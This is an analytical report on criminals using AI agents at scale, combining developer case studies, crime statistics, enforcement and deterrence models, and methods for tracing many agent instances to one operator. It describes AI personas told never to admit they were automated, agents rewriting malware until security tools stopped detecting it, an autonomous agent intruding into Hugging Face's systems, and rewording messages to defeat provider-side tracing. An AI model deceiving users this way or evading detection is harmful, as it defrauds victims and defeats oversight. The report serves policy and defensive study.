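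The firewall intruder had the widest reach of the hackers, but he was mostly a lone offender with a better tool. AWS rates his skill as low to medium. He used at least two commercial AI services to draw up plans and write programs that searched the world for poorly secured devices, much as a botnet would. Over 39 days he got into about 15 devices a day, some of them belonging to the same organisation. He struggled when conditions inside a network differed from the plan, and when a target was well defended he moved on to an easier one. He reached so many devices through repetition, but decisions that needed judgement were still made one network at a time.

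### A fraud run mostly by agents

The dating-app case looks more like the frauds already in police backlogs. A China-based studio built more than 20 apps for American customers and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Matching and messaging used up a quota, and users bought in-app coins to refill it.

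Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, or nearly 170,000 a day. A person typing one message a minute for eight hours would produce 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to match Claude's output. This case passes the test of simultaneous judgement most clearly of all the cases, because each conversation took its own course and thousands could run at once.

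The studio still used some people. It had employees and recruited gig workers, whose profiles appeared in the same feed as the AI personas, about one real person to every three personas. The gig workers made the live video calls and followed users on social media, which persuaded customers that the app was genuine. Even these workers' messages came largely from software. Another model proposed three replies, and the worker tapped one. Any of the employees or gig workers could in principle tell an investigator what they did, but a gig worker paid by the message may know very little about who runs the business.

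Anthropic gives no figure for losses, and some of the 25,000 may never have paid anything. If all of them had complained to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, they would have added about nine days' worth of its usual complaints. Few probably did, because the personas had instructions never to admit they were automated, and someone who spends a few dollars on coins and doesn't get a date has little reason to suspect a crime.

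### What banned accounts were doing

Case studies can't show what a typical criminal does with an AI model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account's risk score, from 0 to 100, is the sum of ratings for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how serious the actual or potential impact was. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second.

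Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used AI to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, which requires decisions on the spot because every network is different. Far more, 560, used it to develop malicious software. Most of the people behind these accounts therefore look like offenders with a better tool. Although 80 per cent of the accounts used an agent, Claude Code, this did not make their users parallel offenders.

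The rise from 33 to 56 per cent is probably partly real, but it is hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed. They picked accounts with enough detail to classify, which may favour busier ones. Their scores measure how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed, so an account can score highly without a known victim. They also conclude that the number of criminals using AI is growing, but a rising share within a selected sample can't establish that. The figures also count accounts rather than people, and one operator may hold several accounts.

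GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used only about 30 recognised attack techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number. Guru and colleagues attribute its danger to how the group arranged its agents to carry out one stage after another. This fits the definition of a parallel offender, who may know only the methods that other criminals know.

### Whose evidence this is

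Nearly all of this evidence comes from a developer describing what happened on its own platform. Anthropic states that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them for being notable and novel. Abuse of its product is embarrassing, but Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence and stands to gain when AI attacks look formidable. Outsiders can't inspect the logs, and CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) relays the cases without independently confirming any of them.

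Some of these accounts have outside support. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on a method the Russian group used against hotel guests. AWS sells security products and recommends several of them at the end of its account, but its evidence came from plans, victim files and programs that the firewall intruder had left on a server anyone could read. AWS therefore did not depend on an AI developer's logs.

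The sample is also incomplete, and the missing cases could be more serious. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, so it would miss an operator who relied on another company's model or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used. It would also miss any customer whose requests looked innocent enough. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to the average AI-assisted crime, and they can't be used to estimate how many operators have escaped notice.

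*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a direct study of criminal communities, reports that criminals have begun using AI in large-scale, low-profit schemes such as simple click fraud, and in the logistics of cybercrime, but that it has not widely disrupted the market for technical skill. Until the end of 2025, criminals mostly used AI in place of pasted code and cheat sheets. In 2026 they widely adopted "vibe coding", where a model writes a program from a plain description, but only those who were already skilled used it effectively.

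That conflicts with Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. The firewall intruder's case supports both views. He got into hundreds of devices with modest skills, but he largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. A model seems to have helped him attack more targets without making his attacks much more sophisticated.

### What British crime figures can detect

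If parallel offending were already common, national crime figures might show it. The National Crime Agency's *How Threats Changed in 2025* (2026) finds that neither the threat to the UK from serious and organised cybercrime nor offenders' overall capabilities increased that year. A few attacks caused very serious harm, but most ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, were no worse than in 2024. The agency saw no substantial change in the overall fraud threat. Survey estimates of fraud rose by 7.6 per cent, or 295,000 offences, in the year to September 2025, but the rise was not statistically significant and could have come from chance in who answered the survey.

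Other sources lean slightly towards an increase in fraud, though none shows a surge. The National Assessment Centre (2026) judged it likely that the fraud threat had grown between 2023 and 2025, which is compatible with little change in the final year. According to Greenberg, members of the industry body Cifas logged more than 444,000 cases in 2025, a record and 6 per cent more than the year before. In its full assessment, the National Crime Agency also found that the harm from fraud had increased, partly because of romance investment scams. Sims reports that the City of London Police see criminals increasingly using AI to support existing types of fraud and to win victims' trust.

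The agency's findings are the best available check on the case studies, but the survey year ended in the month Anthropic discovered GTG-1002, and five of the seven operations came later. The survey is also too imprecise to detect a handful of large operators. If eleven operations each defrauded 25,000 different British adults, they would add 275,000 frauds, which is less than the rise the survey could not distinguish from chance. The figures are therefore good evidence that parallel offending had not transformed British crime by late 2025, but weak evidence about how many operators had started.

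### What may hold the volume down

The known operators have done somewhat less than one might expect if one person can direct so many instances, plausibly because they still have to turn what they steal into money. Anthropic found that people still made the decisions about targeting, reviewing results and getting paid. A copied database earns the thief nothing until the victim pays for silence or somebody buys it, and a large increase in stolen data would probably lower the price.

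Money stolen from bank accounts usually has to pass through money mules, people who let criminals use their accounts to receive and forward it. Suppose an operator steals £1,000 from each of 1,000 victims every day, and banks close each mule's account after £10,000 has gone through. He would need 100 new mules a day, any of whom may keep the money. He may therefore still need a gang to collect the proceeds, even if he can carry out the thefts without one.

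The National Crime Agency offers some indirect support for this limit. It judges that law enforcement, including action against Russian-speaking money laundering networks, restrained the growth of illicit finance in 2025, although criminals' capacity to launder money probably still increased. The agency did not study AI-run crime, so it is an inference that limited laundering capacity holds back offenders who run many AI instances.

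Some crimes avoid using money mules. The extortionist asked for Bitcoin, which he could receive without anyone's bank account but would eventually have to exchange for ordinary money. The dating apps took small payments for what looked like an ordinary service. Anthropic describes a criminal who used bots to open verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and stored them for later. Such accounts might in time replace some of the mules. The need for mules therefore seems to be most limiting for thefts that nobody could mistake for a purchase.

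Victims can run short too. The firewall intruder depended on devices with weak passwords, so he has fewer targets each time an owner sets a stronger one. Operators who search for the same weaknesses also compete for victims, as do fraudsters who approach the same lonely people with similar stories.

Anthropic points out that lower costs make more targets worth attacking. If an attempt costs £50 of a criminal's time and one in a hundred succeeds, he needs £5,000 from each success to break even. If an agent cuts the cost to 50p, he needs only £50, so small shops and people with modest savings become worth attacking. Police are also least likely to investigate these smaller crimes.

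Running costs are a weaker restraint. At one cent per message, the studio's two weeks on the dating apps would have cost about $23,600, or less than a dollar per person contacted. Long intrusions need much more computing for each victim, but an operator can make someone else pay for it. The hacktivist ran his campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model and bill the key's owner. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

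Stolen keys stop working when their owners notice the theft, and developers ban accounts, so operators have to keep finding replacements. There is now a criminal market for these, and some sellers cheat their buyers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it said was discounted access to Claude, but supplied a different model and stole its customers' login details to resell.

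## Whether more offences hide the operator or expose them

An operator who commits thousands of offences gives police thousands of chances to find him, but also more cases than they can investigate. A few simple models show when this volume exposes him and when it protects him. Their probabilities are invented, so they illustrate how the risk of being caught changes but don't estimate its size.

### If every offence is a separate risk

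Suppose each burglary gives police a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching the burglar, and what happens after one burglary has no bearing on the next. His chance of getting away with one is 0.999. To get away with ten he has to be lucky ten times in a row, so the chance is 0.999 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.99. If *q* is the chance of capture for each offence and *n* is the number of offences, his overall risk is

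1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 0.1 per cent, the risk of being caught is 1 per cent after ten offences, 63 per cent after 1,000 and over 99 per cent after 5,000. An operator with 1,000 instances could reach 5,000 offences within a week, so by this formula he should be easier to catch than a burglar.

*How Long Do Offenders Escape Arrest* (Lammers, Bernasco and Elffers, 2012) tested the idea using the Dutch DNA database, following 4,430 people who had left DNA at two or more crime scenes between 2002 and 2009. More than half were still unidentified at the end, but the DNA showed which crimes belonged to the same person. Each further crime raised an offender's risk of arrest at any given time by 19 per cent. Even so, about 35 per cent had still not been arrested eight years after their first recorded crime.

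That supports the direction of the formula, but it is weak evidence about thousands of AI instances. The busiest person in the sample had 35 recorded crimes. Compounding 19 per cent over a hundred crimes would multiply the risk about 36 million times, so the estimate can't be extended that far. The Dutch police also knew from DNA that one person had committed the whole series, and they would not have that evidence for crimes committed by software.

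Some of the Dutch results favour the operator. Offenders whose crimes were all of different kinds had 2.84 times the arrest risk of those who repeated one kind, perhaps because repetition makes a criminal more skilful. An operator running the same fraud on a thousand instances is about as specialised as an offender can get. Bernasco and Lammers (2013), in *Reizende criminelen langer uit handen van de politie*, also found that criminals who offend in many different places stay free longer than those with a small territory. A burglar needs time and petrol to spread out, but the firewall intruder reached devices in more than 55 countries at almost no expense.

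The English fraud figures are a stronger reason for doubt. They show one charge for every 222 recorded frauds. If each fraud carried that risk independently, anyone with 1,000 recorded frauds would have a 99 per cent chance of being charged, and prolific fraudsters would be rare. The scam compounds of Southeast Asia must have passed 1,000 long ago. So either police never open most of the cases, or whatever protects a fraudster in one case also protects him in the others, and probably both are true.

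### If police can open only some of the cases

Suppose police can open *C* investigations a year, however many offences there are, and each investigation has a chance *r* of identifying the operator behind the offence. If *M* equally busy operators are at work, each of them attracts *C*/*M* investigations, and his risk for the year is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*C*/*M*)

The table gives the results when police can open 500 investigations and each has a 1 per cent chance of success.

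| Operators at work | Investigations per operator | Risk to each operator | Operators identified in a year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 39% | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 5 |

This formula does not include the number of instances. With 100 operators, each operator's first five offences raise his risk of being found, because police have the capacity to investigate them. Further offences do not raise it. He can commit 50 or 50,000 and still expect five investigations. If there is only one operator, all 500 investigations concern him, and police will almost certainly find him.

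With 500 investigations a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, police identify at most about five operators a year on average. When there are 100 operators, five arrests remove a twentieth of the offences, and any lasting effect depends on how many new operators start that year.

Real operators won't all commit the same number of offences. If one of the 100 commits half of the total, he faces about 250 investigations and his risk rises to 92 per cent, while the risk to each of the others drops to about 2.5 per cent. An operator who adds instances faster than his rivals therefore raises his own risk and lowers theirs. But if they all double their instances at the same time, nobody's risk changes.

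The model assumes that police pick cases at random, which real police try not to do. In the model, choosing better cases can raise the risk to operators as much as opening more cases does. Raising *r* from 1 to 2 per cent gives each of 100 operators a risk of nearly 10 per cent, and so does doubling the number of investigations. Fraud charges rose after the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau changed how it selected reports, which suggests that choosing better cases, the cheaper option, can work in practice.

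### If one method hides every offence

In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, went to court over a card fraud that should have been impossible if each offence carried its own risk of detection. Fraudsters had set up sham companies and charged small sums, typically between 25 cents and $9, to other people's cards. ITBusiness.ca's *Millions plundered from unsuspecting consumers in online credit card fraud* puts the total at $9.5 million from 1.35 million cards. The *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010) puts it at over $10 million and dates the fraud to 2006 or earlier.

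Even if each card had carried only a one in 100,000 independent risk of exposing the fraudsters, they would have had about one chance in 700,000 of staying hidden. But the FTC still did not know who they were when it sued, and had to name 16 sham companies and "one or more persons" as defendants.

The small sums kept most victims quiet. Cardholders never contested about 94 per cent of the charges, according to ITBusiness.ca. That still left roughly 80,000 complaints, but the fraudsters had hidden themselves in much the same way every time. People who rang the number on their bill got a dead line or a recorded message, and the merchant named on it was a shell. Investigators therefore probably learned little more about who the fraudsters were from all 80,000 complaints than from the first few hundred.

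To include this in the saturation model, suppose a lone operator hides all his offences by the same method, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the method is flawed. Each investigation has a 10 per cent chance of finding him if it is flawed, and no chance otherwise. The average investigation still succeeds 1 per cent of the time, but 500 investigations now give police only a 10 per cent chance of identifying him, down from 99 per cent. Even 5,000 would do no better, because his risk cannot exceed the chance that the method is flawed.

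Sharing a method reduces the risk only slightly when investigations are few. An operator who attracts five of them faces a risk of 4.1 per cent if his offences share a method and 4.9 per cent if they don't. A shared method therefore most helps the operator with the most offences, who would otherwise face the greatest risk. Using a variety of methods also seems to be a mistake. Someone who used ten, each with its own 10 per cent chance of a flaw, would have a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them exposed him. Instances that run from the same model with the same instructions will tend to hide in the same way, even if nobody planned it.

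The drawback is that when the method fails, it fails for every offence at once. Criminal groups around the world relied on an encryption tool called EncroChat until European investigators broke it and gained access to more than 115 million conversations among an estimated 60,000 users. Three years later Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, counted 6,558 arrests, or about one for every nine users. EncroChat served many separate offenders, whereas a parallel offender is one person with many offences. Even so, his risk of exposure would also stay low while the method works, then rise sharply for all his offences when it fails.

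A method can fail at any time, so the risk also depends on how long the operator keeps going. If the method has a 2 per cent chance of failing each month, the risk is 11 per cent over six months and 52 per cent over three years, almost regardless of how many offences he commits. A burglar who wants to steal more has to keep offending for longer, but an operator with a thousand instances can commit years' worth of offences in a few months and then stop.

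### The harm done before an arrest

Even when police are certain to catch the operator, they may catch him late. Suppose detectives take about six months to solve a case with a single arrest. A burglar who commits two burglaries a week will have committed 52 after 26 weeks. An operator whose 1,000 instances each commit two offences a day will have committed 360,000 after 180 days.

Few operators could keep up that rate, because they would face the shortages of victims and money mules that seem to limit the known cases. But the rate isn't far-fetched, since the dating-app studio's AI personas talked to the equivalent of nearly 1,800 people a day, though not every conversation necessarily led to a completed fraud.

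Six months may be optimistic for the police. The offenders whom Lammers and colleagues could identify were identified an average of 26 months after their first recorded crime, and the card fraud had been running for about four years when the FTC went to court. Police would treat a large campaign more urgently than a string of Dutch burglaries, but some delays would remain. If one offence in a thousand yields a usable lead and the leads are independent, an operator committing 2,000 offences a day has an 86 per cent chance of leaving one on the first day. Investigators would spend the rest of the six months following it up, which may mean waiting for a phone company abroad to hand over its records or for a forensic unit to open a laptop. Those steps would take about as long however many offences the operator commits, even though more offences produce the first lead sooner.

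Delay therefore allows far more offences than it does with human offenders. Arresting the operator a month earlier would prevent 60,000 offences, compared with about nine for the burglar. The arrest also prevents more future offences, because it ends 2,000 a day if the operator was the only person who could keep the instances running.

### An announced order of punishment

The operators in these models keep offending regardless of the risk. Kleiman also studied offenders who do respond to risk. In "The Dynamics of Deterrence", he and Beau Kilmer looked for a way to restore compliance without hiring more enforcers. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, presents the idea as a two-player game.

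Al and Bob are subject to a rule. Obeying it costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and neither has any scruples about breaking it. The enforcer can punish only one violation in each round. Al chooses first, and Bob sees what Al has done.

If Al breaks the rule and Bob obeys, Al is certain to pay $15, which is more than obeying would have cost him. If both break it, each has an even chance of the penalty and pays $7.50 on average, which is less than the cost of obeying. Bob will therefore break the rule if Al does. Al can work this out, so he breaks it and Bob follows. Every round then has two violations and one punishment. If the enforcer could punish both men in a round, both would obey and it would never have to punish anyone.

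Kleiman's remedy gets the same result with the original capacity. The enforcer announces that if both men break the rule, Al will be the one to pay. Al is now certain to pay $15 if he breaks it, so he obeys. Bob is then the only possible violator and faces the same certainty, so he obeys too. In theory the enforcer can rank any number of people this way, because nobody wants to be the first violator on the list. According to the abstract that Computational Legal Studies reproduces, concentrating punishment this way can tip a group into obedience with less punishment overall than spreading it at random, especially if warnings come first.

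The warnings have to reach the people they are meant for. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of police programmes that work on this principle, describes officers delivering an explicit threat to those people. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* proposes the same approach for insurance fraud, and cites research in which a written reminder of the penalties changed how policyholders behaved. An insurer has its customers' names and addresses, but police who don't know who or where an operator is cannot put him at the top of a list. They could perhaps rank offences instead, for instance by announcing that the next attack on a hospital will get every available investigator, but they would still have to find the attacker.

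### Al and Bob with one owner

Kleiman's 2005 report contains a larger version of the game. A thousand commuters can park legally for $10 or illegally at the risk of a $30 ticket, and the only ticket-writer can issue 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, the expected cost is $3 each, so nobody has a reason to stop. Kleiman would send the ticket-writer to the front of the car park every morning. The 100 drivers parked there would be sure of a ticket and would stop parking illegally. The drivers behind them would then be sure of a ticket, and so on row by row until this was true of everyone.

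Kleiman noticed that all 1,000 commuters could defeat this by agreeing to park illegally on the same day, which would swamp the ticket-writer again. He wasn't much worried, because they would have to "hold a meeting or form a conspiracy" first, but one person who owned all 1,000 cars would not need to do either.

Kleiman and Kilmer's game has no such player, so the following extension is this report's own. Suppose Al and Bob are two AI instances with the same owner, who pays every cost. The $10 cost of obeying is the profit the owner gives up when an instance commits no offence.

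| | Cost when Al and Bob are separate people | Cost to a single owner |
|---|---|---|
| Both obey | $10 each | $20 |
| One breaks the rule | $15 for the violator, $10 for the other | $25 |
| Both break the rule | $7.50 each on average | $15 |

The owner does best by breaking the rule twice. Announcing that Al will pay makes no difference, because the owner pays $15 whichever instance the enforcer picks. The announcement worked on two separate people only because Al had to bear the whole penalty while Bob paid nothing. A human gang could also get round it if Bob agreed to compensate Al, but Al would have to trust him to pay, whereas a single owner needs no such agreement.

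His advantage grows with the size of the fleet. The owner of 1,000 cars would pay $10,000 a day to park them all legally, or $3,000 in tickets to park them all illegally, wherever the ticket-writer starts. Parking only a few illegally would be his worst choice, because each would get a ticket. So he will park either all or none of them illegally, and the city would need enough ticket-writers to issue at least 334 tickets a day to make him stop.

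A penalty that covers the whole fleet would work better. Suppose the city can fine the owner for all 1,000 cars, a total of $30,000, once it identifies him. He will then park legally if he thinks the chance of being identified is more than one in three, whether he has ten cars or a million. So fines can still deter the owner of a large fleet if police can connect its offences and hold him liable for all of them.

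Both conditions are hard to meet. An operator may have hidden or spent the money, so a fine of a million pounds may recover little. A prison sentence cannot grow in proportion to 360,000 offences. Kleiman doubted the assumption of a calculating offender for many ordinary criminals, but it seems more reasonable for an operator who budgets for computing time and compares returns across a thousand instances. If police can make a credible threat, such an operator is more likely than a drunken burglar to respond to it.

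### More investigators or better information

*Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) models the same shortage with an authority that must set its number of investigators in advance. Two people each choose no crime, a moderate crime or a severe one. The authority sees only imperfect signs of what each has done and can investigate only one person, so it picks whoever looks more suspicious.

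In this model, the same people can settle into either no crime or a crime wave if the gain from severe crime lies in a middle range. The range starts at half the maximum penalty because each of two offenders has an even chance of escaping investigation. With Kleiman's $15 penalty, it starts at $7.50. A gain of $10 falls within the range as long as the authority can usually tell an offender from an innocent person.

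Bond and Hagerty show that during a crime wave, lowering the penalty for moderate crime always helps at first, because it gives people who would have committed the severe crime a reason to commit the moderate one instead. Outside a crime wave, the same change can backfire by tempting people who would otherwise have obeyed the law.

Hiring more investigators can also lead an offender to commit a bigger crime. In a group of thieves who each steal small sums, one might consider emptying his victims' accounts instead. If the authority has good information, he would stand out, and even a small staff would probably investigate him. Extra investigators therefore add little to his risk from emptying accounts but a lot to his risk from small thefts. That gives him less reason to keep to small thefts, so he may decide to empty the accounts. This happens only under particular conditions, and extra investigators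 also make it more likely that nobody offends at all. Better information about whom to investigate reduces crime in the same setting without this side effect, so Bond and Hagerty think it is often the better use of extra money.

This is a mathematical result with no data behind it, and it assumes that offenders make their decisions separately. I would still give it some weight, because the saturation model also implies that choosing cases well is valuable. The most useful information for police facing a parallel offender would be which of their thousands of cases have the same operator.

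### Filling the queue on purpose

An operator can use up enforcement capacity without committing more of the crimes he profits from. Suppose the lone operator in the saturation model commits 10,000 offences, then has his instances send the police 990,000 false reports that look just like real ones. Only about five of the 500 investigations will concern one of his 10,000 offences, and his risk falls from 99 per cent to 5 per cent. The false reports protect him as much as 99 rival operators would. They may also expose him, since sending them is an offence and each one could be traced, so the tactic works only if the reports are at least as hard to trace to him as the crimes.

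Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California, showed how one caller can tie up the emergency services. He specialised in swatting, making false emergency calls to send armed police to other people's addresses. The US Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree* counts more than 375 swatting and threat calls between about August 2022 and January 2024. He claimed to have planted bombs or to be about to start shooting, and his targets included schools, religious institutions and government officials. He also advertised the service online for a fee. In some cases officers entered homes with their weapons drawn and detained the people inside. Officers and dispatchers dealing with his calls were not available for other emergencies.

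Police arrested him in January 2024 over one call, a threat he had made against a religious institution in Florida the previous May. The FBI, the Secret Service and at least six state and local agencies worked on the investigation. The case fits the exposure formula in one respect, since a single call was enough to get him arrested, but by then he had been making such calls for well over a year.

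His punishment also shows how far the law is from a penalty that covers a whole fleet of AI instances. He pleaded guilty to four counts, each with a maximum of five years, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of ‘Swatting’ Calls*. The judge may have taken the other calls into account, but his 48-month sentence works out to about four days per call. The maximum for those four counts would have been the same if he had made 37,500 calls.

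Filion averaged less than one call a day, spread across the United States, so he never came close to saturating the country's emergency services. The same number of calls would do much more damage in one place. If each call occupies four officers for two hours, 375 calls take 3,000 officer-hours. In a city with 200 officers on duty, that is 15 hours of work for every officer, and an operator with 375 instances could create it in a few minutes.

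Dispatchers who had taken hundreds of false calls in one afternoon would have to start doubting callers, and some of those callers would be telling the truth.

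## Tracing many instances back to one operator

If one operator commits a thousand frauds of £50 each and nobody connects them, police would probably drop every case at triage. Connecting them creates a single £50,000 case with evidence from a thousand victims, which police might well give to a detective.

Case linkage shows that the thousand cases share one offender, and attribution identifies that person. Police can do either without the other. In the Dutch DNA study, they had linked the crimes of many people they could not name. A force may also trace one £50 fraud to a named person without ever learning about the other 999, so that he faces the penalty for that fraud alone.

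Finding an account or a server is only a step toward finding a person. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that nobody can ask whether a human did wrong until someone has tied an AI agent's actions to a specific human. Closer surveillance doesn't solve this, because one can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant" (*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, 2026).

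### What a thousand instances share

Instances that victims see as unrelated may still use the same account, server or bank. The records that would show this belong to different organisations, and police hold almost none of them.

| Shared trace | Who holds the record | How an operator can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Account with a model provider | the provider, with the conversations if it keeps them | stolen access keys, many accounts, running the model himself |
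| Rented servers and web addresses | hosting companies and domain registrars | false names, resellers, hacked machines |
| Payment routes | banks, card processors, cryptocurrency exchanges | money mules and shell companies |
| Programs and files left behind | victims and the security firms they hire | having an agent rewrite them |
| Standing instructions and working habits | mainly the model provider | a separate set-up for each group of instances |

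Agents use many of the same networks and accounts as people, so they are not inherently more anonymous, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026). They are difficult to trace because the evidence is split between the victim and the model provider. The victim sees the messages or the break-in but can't tell which model produced them or which customer was paying for it. The provider has the customer's account and the whole conversation but doesn't know which conversation caused the harm.

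In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the evidence was split between the victim and the operator. Hugging Face detected an autonomous agent in its systems, contained it and began to reconstruct what it had done. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own tests. As Chocron and colleagues recount, the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected. OpenAI, which was running the agents, was itself looking for the problem, which no criminal operator would do.

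People who carry out physical errands for an agent may not help investigators much either. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where one agent advertised for someone to meet its user outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Someone hired that way to collect a parcel of stolen goods might not know a crime was involved. They could tell police which account hired them and how it paid, but probably nothing else.

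### One operator's mistakes

Separate break-ins can have a common source, as they did with a French-speaking affiliate of ShinyHunters who used the name frkoo among others. (Anthropic treats frkoo as separate from the hacktivist described earlier, who also spoke French.) Ten rented Amazon machines downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. A second system gathered stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. Most of the breaches that Anthropic confirmed as frkoo's began with credentials from these two systems. A single victim would have seen only a login with a valid key.

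The operator was also careless. Frkoo exposed the address of a server used to prepare attacks, along with several access codes for automated accounts on Telegram. A relay server had its login details written into its code, and at least one file went to a public website from inside a victim's network.

Anthropic lists these as lapses without saying which of them, if any, tied the breaches together, but one such mistake can connect every breach that passed through the same equipment. If the exposed address appears in two victims' records, the cases are probably related, and the hosting company may know who rents the machine. If the relay's password turns up in a program found elsewhere, the program and the relay probably have the same owner.

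Stolen access keys make tracing harder because they point to a victim instead of the operator. If an investigator asks the model provider whose key was used for the requests, the provider will name the company it was stolen from. The hacktivist exploited this by sending his requests through software that switched between stolen keys and mixed his traffic with that of their owners.

A stolen key slows investigators down and might lead them to suspect the wrong people, but they may still be able to identify the offender. The key's owner can say which requests it did not make, and those requests may contain clues to who did. Frkoo used a stolen key to continue building a shop for stolen payment cards, whose web address imitated that of the French national police. The records under the victim's name therefore included work on Frkoo's own business.

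An attack's sophistication used to be another clue to who was behind it, since only governments and well-funded gangs could afford specialists to build their tools. Anthropic concludes that this clue is no longer reliable. A lone hacktivist and a Russian espionage group now work in much the same way.

Investigators can also mistake unrelated criminals for one operator. Anyone can download public attack software such as PentAGI, and break-ins that use the same software will look alike. This is a reason for some caution about Anthropic's conclusion that several ShinyHunters affiliates, each with different tools, belonged to one operation. Anthropic based that conclusion on similar approaches and aims, which are weaker evidence than a shared server.

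### When a new style costs nothing

Detectives link burglaries partly by the distance between them and how the burglar got in. Neither clue helps much with offences committed through software, because an agent can reach any country and word every message differently with almost no effort. Programs are becoming easy to vary as well. When security software detected one of the Russian group's tools, the group's agents kept rewriting it until the software stopped detecting it.

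Other traces are harder or more expensive to change. A new web address costs a few pounds and takes a little time to set up, while a new bank account may need another money mule. An operator who reuses addresses or accounts to save money or effort can give himself away, however varied his agents' output is.

A network of about 70 fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The sites supported different sides in different countries, so readers would have had little reason to connect them. But the operator made them easier to link by registering their web addresses from France within ten weeks and putting them all on shared hosting. Anthropic connected the sites to a single account and then to a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles.

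Operators also tend to reuse instructions, which leaves another trace. In some influence campaigns, files telling the model what to write appeared almost word for word in hundreds of sessions. Readers saw a variety of articles, but the model provider could see that they came from the same template. As agents get better at varying what victims see, more of the useful evidence will probably be in the provider's records.

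Comparing crime reports by computer could also find a large operator, if his reports share some constant feature. England and Wales recorded about 1.2 million frauds in a year, which makes roughly 750 billion possible pairs. If software wrongly matched one unrelated pair in a million, it would produce 750,000 false links, or about one per report. An operator with three frauds on file would be hard to pick out, since each of his reports would have only two true links. If he had 1,000, each would have 999, and the group would stand out. Such a group might still be the work of many criminals using the same software, so police would need a trace such as a shared payment account to confirm that one operator was responsible.

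### Planting something for the agent to read

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link the victim's evidence to the provider's records. Suppose a fraudster's agent is exchanging messages with a pensioner. An investigator takes over the pensioner's side and mentions a made-up reference number. The agent has to pass the message to its model, so the number enters the provider's records. The investigator then asks the provider which account received that number within a few minutes of the message being sent.

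In the tests, this method found every planted reference code when the operator did not try to hide. An operator who expects it can have software reword each message before it reaches the model. The investigator can then plant features of meaning or style, such as an angry tone combined with a particular topic, which survive rewording better. Each feature is common on its own, so the provider looks for conversations that contain most of a secret combination.

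The results below are for combinations of five features. In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible features but not which five the investigator chose, and he tries to replace every listed feature he finds.

| What the agent was doing | Traced, no evasion | Traced after rewording | Traced after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
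| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Holding a conversation | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Attacking a website | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting defeats the method in most conversations, and conversations are where a fraud investigator would need it. If nine features are planted instead of five, the same attack only cuts the share traced from 100 to 84.7 per cent. But planting nine also doubles the length of the messages and loses more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which is a serious handicap for an agent trying to collect somebody's bank details.

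Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. If 100,000 conversations are under way when the investigator plants the features, a 1.5 per cent error rate produces 1,500 innocent matches. But when an operator runs thousands of instances, the investigator can repeat the search with new features. A second search would leave about 22 innocent accounts that had matched both times, and a third would probably leave none. The guilty account would match all three times in about nine cases out of ten. These estimates assume that chance matches are independent and that the operator uses one account throughout. If he spreads his instances across hundreds of accounts, repeated searches will keep finding different ones.

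These were laboratory tests. A small AI model wrote the conversations, and the false-match rate for website attacks comes from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and attack sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Still, the proposal addresses the right problem. Chocron and colleagues point out that investigators can already trace single incidents by combining company records with court orders, but lack a way to do this for thousands.

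### Who runs the model

That method depends on the provider keeping records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that a company running a model for its customers can by default see the model's inputs and outputs, while a service the agent uses, such as a booking site, sees only its own interactions with the agent. Some providers promise business customers that they will not keep logs, though Google's version of this promise allowed it to keep records for 72 hours. Under these promises, automatic monitoring can still stop abuse as it happens, but someone investigating a month later will have no conversations to read.

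An operator who runs an open-weight model on his own machines leaves no record with any model provider, and Chocron and colleagues exclude such operators from their method. But many people use open-weight models through hosting services such as OpenRouter, which also have customer accounts, so using one can still leave a record with the host.

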